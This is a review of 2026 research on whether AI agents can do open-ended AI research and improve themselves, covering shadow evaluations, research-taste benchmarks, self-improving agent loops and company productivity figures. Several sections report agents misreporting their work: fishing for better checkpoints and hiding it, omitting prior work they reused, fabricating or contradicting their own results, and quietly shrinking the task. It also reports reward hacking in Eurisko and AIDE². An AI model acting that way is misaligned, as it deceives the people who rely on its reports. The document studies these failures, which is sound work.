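*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from August 2026, reports case studies using a method that the researchers call shadow evaluation. An agent attempts the main question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper review the attempt. They have spent months thinking about the question, so they can judge an answer in detail. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS.

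For one question, the agent had to find out whether a language model's "persona", meaning a stable pattern of behaviour, can be described as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from their training examples, so the agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

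Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional GPU credit and full web access. The authors helped set these budgets but gave no hints about which approaches looked promising.

Both authors rejected the agents' papers they reviewed. On a six-point scale, the personas paper scored 2 ("reject") and the alarm paper scored 1 ("strong reject"). David Africa of AISI, who reviewed the personas paper, called its choice of experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tested a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. That agent proposed a different alarm, which beat two earlier methods on artificially altered data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data (guessing would score 0.5).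 Nguyen thought this alarm was essentially a published method.

The agents produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. Researchers already knew that training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

The engineering went much better than the research. The agents repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the collaborators surveyed before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. They also asked both agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were so hard to read.

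### How the projects went wrong

Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tried it on a small dataset that it had written or altered itself, and dropped the idea when the test failed. By repeating this process, the agents moved from their best ideas to their weakest, even though an experiment that is too small will often miss a real effect.

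The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having got some encouraging results from the first method. The researchers had seen agents stop early in pilot runs, so they had set a minimum of 48 hours before an agent could start writing, but a second AI agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it argued that no alarm of the kind requested could exist.

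Each agent could send its drafts to another AI model for review. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The reviews listed serious objections next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Both agents also gave too much importance to a favourable verdict from the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

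The personas and alarm agents both declared themselves finished before the original five-day deadline, although a researcher with a rejected draft and money left over would normally keep working. The personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the alarm agent about 40 percent. The team gave them another day. The personas agent used it for a nine-hour test of one new method, which failed. The alarm agent submitted a paper that its own reviewer still rated a "weak reject". The researchers suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

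The agents also lost track of simple instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

### How much two rejections can show

A different scaffold might have helped, since the OpenClaw bug forced the alarm agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had been working on. But the two papers were about equally poor, which suggests that the restarts weren't the main problem. The team then repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI makes for it. This agent found a real dataset, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new. It had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

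The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he wouldn't put that in a real review. Someone who had never seen that paper might have been kinder. But only a very strong bias would explain scores of 1 and 2, and the AI reviewer, which had no competing paper, didn't accept the drafts either. Its verdict is weak support, however, because it was never given a good paper in this experiment and might have rejected that too.

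The small sample matters more, because agents that could answer 30 percent of such questions well enough for publication would still fail both questions in a two-question test about half the time. So the scores rule out little except near-certain success. The logs are better evidence, because the same faults appeared in the two main runs, two pilot runs and the run with Codex.

Interpreting logs leaves room for opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to an early belief. Kapoor and Narayanan are known sceptics of explosive progress, and a sceptic is likely to reach a diagnosis like "lack of judgement" first. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future tests, which would help guard against this tendency.

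### Looking for a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, depends less on opinion because it has a numerical target. It is still more open-ended than most scored tasks because the agent has to invent a method instead of tuning one. Each agent had to improve on a strong existing technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

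GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one GPU for four months. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it also made training significantly slower, so it has to be compared with what SDPO can do in the same time. After making that adjustment and excluding illegitimate gains, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

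Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will make it look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also described the new parts of the methods at length, although those parts did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods were based on.

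An agent that does this is less useful than its score suggests, because a person has to check all its results. In the shadow evaluations, however, the researchers found no significant reward hacking. Agents working under the main ones invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case, as instructed. One reason for the difference may be that InnovationEval gave its agents a number to raise, whereas the shadow evaluations rewarded a convincing paper.

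SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success, and the comparison leaves out other researchers' failed ideas. Many competent researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it too. The result shows that these two agents couldn't produce a discovery of that size on demand, but it doesn't show how far they are from matching an ordinary researcher.

### When the model already knows the answer

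While Owen and Bye were finishing their work, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Tests of these models could therefore show whether they were able to make the method work, but not whether they would have invented it.

None of the models fully succeeded. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the method never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still didn't match the original score.

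These runs cast some doubt on the view that agents can already do the engineering and lack only good ideas. Fable 5.1 had an idea that was known to work but dropped it after a few failures, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped theirs. Getting a new training method to work usually means deciding whether a bad result comes from the idea, the settings or a bug, which takes research judgement even when someone else supplied the idea.

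The runs also show how quickly this kind of test becomes outdated. ResearchGym similarly withholds the new method described in each of five published papers. It is much cheaper to run, using one GPU for up to 24 hours, but its papers date from 2025, so a newer model may recall the missing method from its training data. InnovationEval will need a new paper for each generation of models, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test on other papers.

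### Fifteen follow-up studies

Another way to keep the answer out of the training data is to ask for research that nobody has done. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all from United States national laboratories, who proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One project was to find how much noise a method for quantum computers could tolerate before its output failed. About half the projects, including that one, had no single number to improve, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

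The scientists also listed what a follow-up would have to establish, and the agents received this list in advance. The agents had no time limit, and if one stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times and asked it to check its own work. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, at about 14 hours per paper.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The grading was strict, since failing any one item disqualified a paper. If a list had 20 items and a paper had an independent 95 percent chance of passing each, it would pass them all only 36 percent of the time. The papers clearly failed to meet the scientists' standard, but that doesn't mean they were all worthless.

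Lee and colleagues found that 114 papers failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Earlier audits of AI-written papers had found the same faults. Six of the nine agents failed on every paper. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers. Lee and colleagues analysed how reliable and consistent its judgments were, but a model may be more lenient towards papers that resemble what it would have written. Its lead over the other agents is therefore less certain than the overall result that no paper passed, because leniency would have led to more passes.

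The agents' faults resemble those in the shadow evaluations. They checked their own work too leniently, seldom went back to try something different, and reduced the scope of what the scientist had asked for without saying so. Most of the projects were in physics, chemistry and materials science rather than AI, so these faults don't seem specific to AI research.

### Testing judgement separately

Several tests try to isolate research judgement from the many other skills that a whole project requires. In *TASTE*, from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared the choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. A model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so even the best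 result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The human figure shows that the experts often disagree, which limits how well any model could do. *TASTE* also tests judgement before any experiments are run, and a researcher who picks a mediocre proposal can still recover by noticing early that it isn't working.

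Anthropic tested a model's judgement in the middle of a project by comparing its proposed next step with the one a researcher had taken. The model's proposal was better in 64 percent of 129 cases. But Anthropic had chosen those cases because the researcher had gone astray, which made the human choice easy to beat. Where the researcher had chosen well, the model did better only about 20 percent of the time.

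The combined figure depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong at one moment in ten, the model would beat them about 24 percent of the time overall. They would have to go wrong at about two moments in three for it to beat them half the time. The comparison therefore suggests that the model could be valuable as a second opinion, if the researcher can recognise the better suggestion, but it gives no reason to let the model choose every step.

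The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026). It counts choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results as parts of "research taste", and tests the last two. The model designs experiments for one of eight fixed problems, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model can't do well merely by writing better code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

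Sherburn measures taste by how much compute a model saves. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The range of error is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. The study used 24 experts, an average of three per task, and a larger group might have included a better one.

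If this result holds up, it matters for the growth models, in which a shortage of compute for experiments can stop an acceleration. Choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times as many chips for them. Sherburn also finds that the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Their final scores show no such change, and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert needs 10 hours of compute to reach a score of 60 and another 30 hours to reach 62. A model that reaches 62 in 10 hours has a multiplier of 4, although it scores only two points higher than the expert did after 10 hours. The faster trend therefore shows that models are reaching expert results with less compute, but it is weaker evidence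 of whether they can surpass those results.

*TasteVal* and the shadow evaluations seem to contradict each other partly because they test different decisions. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn chose the problem, and a score showed how well the model had done. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer, and they got this wrong by treating a few failed tests as proof that something was impossible. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the Opus 4.8 that Kapoor and Narayanan's team used, so progress between models may explain part of the difference.

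### Newer models

Any of these results could be out of date within months. The shadow-evaluation team plans to test Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on more papers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already released stronger models than those. The team left Fable 5 out of its first study because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If those restrictions also affected its performance on InnovationEval, Fable 5's failure there may understate what such a model can do for Anthropic's own staff.

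Some of the faults, however, have lasted through several generations of models. *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 AI research tasks, tested models from the time of GPT-5 and Claude 4 and found that they were impatient, managed resources poorly and relied too much on standard templates. In 2026, Opus 4.8 still left most of its budget unspent. Honesty may be improving faster, at least in OpenAI's models. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check almost twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

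Epoch AI has also tried newer models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they apply to people, and the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two newer models also fell short of the standard for an employee. The tasks include graphic design, so a model could fall short for reasons that have little to do with research.

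## Experiments in which AI improves itself

A direct test of Good's loop is to let an AI system improve itself, then check whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Most experiments do only the first part. For example, an agent might rewrite its own code and raise its success rate on a set of programming problems from 20 to 30 percent. To find out whether the improvement is recursive, researchers have to give the old and new agents the same code to improve and the same budget. If each raises the success rate by 5 points, the new agent is better at programming but no better at improving agents. If the old one adds 5 points and the new one adds 8, the loop was recursive, at least for that round.

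Recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee acceleration, which requires an r above 1 in the growth models. Zhao Zhimin (2026), in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？*, counts a change as an improvement only if it remains in the system's weights, memory, tools or code after the system finishes its answer.

### Two early designs

Douglas Lenat's 1981 program Eurisko solved problems with rules of thumb. It could also write new rules, change old ones and rate their usefulness, and it could apply this process to itself. Lenat entered it in a national championship for Traveller TCS, a game of space battles. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated fights and learned from its defeats. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the game's rules.

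But Zhao also recounts how one of Eurisko's rules earned a nearly perfect rating without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery. Such reward hacking is especially harmful in a self-improving program, because the ratings decide what the program builds on next. Eurisko also doesn't meet the standard for recursion if Solomonoff was right that it never devised good rules of thumb for improving itself.

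Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates to 2003, would avoid false ratings by changing its own code only when it finds a mathematical proof that the change would increase its expected success at its goal. Nobody has built a practical version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a tool for running tests might help a coding agent, or it might confuse a model that learned to work with a different tool. Proof checkers have since become important in mathematics, but nobody knows how to state as a theorem that a tool will help a model fix bugs.

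### One loop, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round on its main benchmark then goes as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent.
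3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to another 140.
4. The software adds every working agent to the archive, including those that do worse than their parents, and discards the rest.

Keeping the weaker agents helped. Twice on the way to the final agent, a change lowered the score, but later changes built on it produced an agent better than all its predecessors.

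The success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in existing software, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, so the selection process had made it look better than it was.

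The changes were ones a competent engineer would suggest. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that had played no part in the run, raising its success rate on SWE-bench from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. However, the researchers had deliberately started with a very basic agent, so much of the gain came from catching up with what people already knew how to build.

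The agent could change its prompts, tools and working routine. People held constant the model's weights, the tests, the number of rounds, and the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive.

The study's most useful evidence on recursion comes from a control experiment in which the original agent did all the rewriting, however good the agents it produced became. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, whereas they kept rising when improved agents did the rewriting. This is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which makes sense because an agent with better editing tools can edit its own code better. The experiment doesn't show that the gains grew from round to round.

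The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* disputes this, having found a mismatch between agents' scores and their potential for further improvement, and judges an agent by how well its descendants do instead. If that is right, a loop that selects for high scores may not be selecting the agents best able to improve themselves. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes a similar system, more cautiously calls gains in coding ability "hopefully compounding".

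### A faster way to train Gemini

Google has used its language model, Gemini, to speed up Gemini's own training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini proposes changes to a program and automatic evaluators score the results. Google used the agent to improve a program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. VentureBeat reports that the operation became 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

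Those two figures illustrate Amdahl's law. If the whole saving came from that one operation, the operation had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. A 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it barely speeds up the arrival of the next Gemini. AlphaEvolve could change only the program it was working on, and people chose that program and what the evaluators would measure.

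A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The agent had also found better rules for managing a cache (a store of frequently used data) in two days, a job that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training. Better chips could help future models more than a 1 percent saving does, but the chips have to be manufactured first, which delays the improvement.

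### Eight days of rewriting

The startup Weco AI came closer to testing Good's idea on AI research itself. It announced a system called AIDE² in July 2026 and described it in full that September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). AIDE² has an inner agent, which works on scored tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and an outer agent, which rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new inner agent gets a higher grade than the best previous version on the same budget. The grade depends on data that the inner agent never sees, which makes cheating harder.

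In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the eight-day run also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

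The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution so far. The final agent kept several strategies going and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also stopped putting the full history of its work into every prompt, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for trying things. Another new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice in the later tests.

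The final agent also cheated less often on a separate set of tasks about speeding up code for chips. It cheated in 32 percent of 38 cases, compared with 55 percent for the starting agent and 39 percent for the human-built one. The difference between the final agent and the human-built one is only three cases.

People fixed the tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting rewrites and the language models behind both agents. Weco's human-built outer agent also stayed fixed and wrote all 99 proposals, so the improved agent did none of the improving. Weco calls this recursive self-improvement because each round edits the last accepted version. By the stricter standard, the run showed improvement but didn't test recursion. Progress didn't speed up either. The first two accepted rewrites came within six proposals and the other five took another 79, as one would expect if the same improver had used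 up its easiest ideas.

Weco then ran an "ignition test". It put the best agent from the first 50 rounds in the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in that role for three more. All six runs started with the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one. That would be a major advantage if it held up, but Weco considers three runs each too few to tell. More runs would have been too expensive.

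Matching two years of human work is a respectable result. But the ignition test didn't show whether self-improvement had made the agent better at making improvements, because it didn't also compare the agent with the one Weco started from.

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that in its July announcement, Weco claimed only Level 1, or "Net Positive", on its own scale. Level 1 means a sustained improvement that carries over to new tasks and beats a fair human-built competitor on a fixed budget. Weco didn't claim Level 2, "Ignition", in which the improved agent is also a better improver, and it didn't believe the system was near an intelligence explosion.

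### Changing the model's weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² only rewrite the software around a language model. A model can also change its own weights by training on its own output. In STaR, a 2022 method that Zhao describes, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process with its new weights. When it gets a problem wrong, it is given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. People still choose the problems and supply the answers.

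*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) takes a more direct approach, in which the model edits its own weights. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen and kept improving for eight rounds. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 percent. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves, so the ability may appear only above a certain size. But a model could improve for eight rounds without getting any better at editing, so this isn't yet evidence of recursion.

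### What checking costs

Testing every change takes computation. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much by giving the same series of programming tasks to six agents, five of which learned from experience. They counted the tokens each agent used on the tasks and on improving itself. Three of the learning agents always used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks, in one case almost four times as many. Between 75 and 94 percent of the tokens used for improvement went to checking whether changes worked.

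One of the other agents kept a short set of notes about its failures and updated them every four tasks, without testing whether the notes helped. It did at least as well as the three methods in every comparison and used about two thirds fewer tokens. On one series of tasks, it solved 78.7 percent with 215 million tokens, while the best of the three solved 77.5 percent with 763 million. That difference is a single task out of 89, which is too small to show that the notes worked better.

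The comparison puts the expensive methods at a disadvantage because the series of tasks were short. After every 15 software-repository tasks, the agents lost everything they had learned. A company that used an improved agent millions of times could easily recover the cost of testing it. Testing is a more serious problem for an intelligence explosion, because each round has to wait for the previous round's tests, and better ideas don't make those tests any faster.

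Researchers are looking for ways to improve agents without running each new version on a benchmark. ELITE, a method from November 2026 that 虎嗅网 describes, instead has an agent read the code of several new versions and combine their best features. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long.

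Even if tests were free, a fixed test would limit improvement. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. The Cambridge team and its collaborators therefore change the evaluator along with the agent. That could remove the limit, but it also makes the evaluator harder to trust, as Lenat found when Eurisko's rules could influence their own ratings.

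### Whether the gains compound

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Both conclusions fit the experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control is an example of the limited kind of recursion, while Weco looked for a stronger kind in its ignition test and did not find it. The November results, which came after the survey, report higher scores and cheaper rounds. To establish acceleration, an experiment would have to have each new version run the next round, keep the budget the same, and show that the gains were growing or arriving faster.

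The survey's conclusion is weaker evidence that acceleration can't happen. Six runs could easily miss a moderate advantage. Most of these experiments also kept the language model fixed. Better software can get only so much out of the same model, so gains would probably level off even if a loop that also improved the model could keep going. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs and train a new model, but they left this for later because it takes so much compute. Only a few companies could run that experiment at the scale of the leading models.

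## What AI companies report about their own research

The companies that could run that experiment already use AI to build their next models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures on how they do it. Most of the figures cover things that are easy to count, such as how long agents run or how much code they write, and a company could double either one without improving its models any faster.

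### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements and published no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the system qualified.

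OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Unlike an intern, a researcher has to recognise bad questions to be very useful.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. An agent running nonstop completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so the figure amounts to about one agent per employee running day and night. OpenAI measured running time, although Kahn describes the result as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one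 that spends the night finding a better training method.

Usage also varies widely around the average. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Researchers at OpenAI who run experiments are each running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute has also grown a lot, so AI agents may not be the main reason.

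A company's total compute use can stay almost the same while work on its most advanced model falls sharply. This happened at OpenAI in August. The company had early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted where staff could run the model. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but total compute use hardly changed because researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models.

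OpenAI also classified the agents' work using Epoch AI's taxonomy, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, with large increases in technical help and experiment monitoring. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because fewer people came.

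High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. This is only weak evidence for OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. A decision to drop a project might take 50 tokens, while writing the program for that project would have taken 100,000.

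OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from a short hint to rescuing a failing attempt. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Agents may do worse on the excluded tasks, since work that is hard to judge is often hard to do.

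### Eight times as much code

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 percent figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than typed by a person. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

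AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google, according to a 2026 Alphabet publication that Chan and colleagues cite in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Google and Anthropic may count AI-generated code differently, so the gap between their figures doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

AI can write a larger share of the code without more work getting done. If Claude only typed what an engineer would have typed, at the same speed, its share could reach 100 percent with no gain in output. Total volume is a more useful measure, and Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

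METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates how much more research Anthropic's researchers do if they produce eight times as much code. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In his simplest model, the overall gain is the gain in code raised to the power of the fraction of time spent coding. Since that fraction is one half, the gain is the square root of 8, so each researcher would produce about 2.8 times as much research.

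Kwa then checked whether the answer depends on how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking and writing. He measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which the growth models use for labour and compute:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
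| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The final column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. When code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. An elasticity of 0 is impossible because code output could then have at most doubled.

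There are good reasons to doubt the calculation's assumption that a line of code in 2026 is equal to a line in 2024. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers' finished work contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, Kwa's rough central figure, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output falls to 2.1-fold in the simplest model. People also write programs they would once have considered a waste of time. For example, Kwa's colleagues made a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

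Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He notes that the gain could be higher, since AI presumably helps with more than code.

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up a laboratory by less than that, because their experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stays the same, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. The exponents are guesses, but with any reasonable values, the eightfold increase in code produces a much smaller increase in the pace of research.

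As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, which Amdahl's law would predict when only one step of a process speeds up. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That makes it a valuable but incomplete extra check on code by very good engineers.

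### How much faster people feel

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI model. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

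Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour on the clock, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding. An employee could truthfully report four times the output on a project but work much less than four times as fast overall, if much of the week goes on tasks that AI barely speeds up.

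The 2025 METR trial is the best-known reason to distrust such estimates. METR gave open-source developers a series of programming jobs and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. As Kwa recounts, the developers thought the jobs had taken about 20 percent less time with AI, but they had taken about 20 percent more.

That result is now largely out of date as a measure of AI, because the developers used models from early 2025. Kwa also attributes part of their error to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. But the result still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

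METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could no longer measure the speedup reliably. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If half of all developers worked twice as fast with AI and the other half only 1.2 times as fast, and the first half refused to take part, the trial would measure a speedup of only 1.2 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its new data very weak evidence of how much.

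A survey avoids the problem of refusals but brings back the problem of misjudgement. METR (2026) asked survey participants separately about speed and about the value of what they produced. The two can differ, since someone might finish a job twenty times as fast that was hardly worth doing. According to Kwa, participants reported an average gain of around twofold, half of what Anthropic's staff reported. METR calls surveys "flawed but useful". In May, however, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

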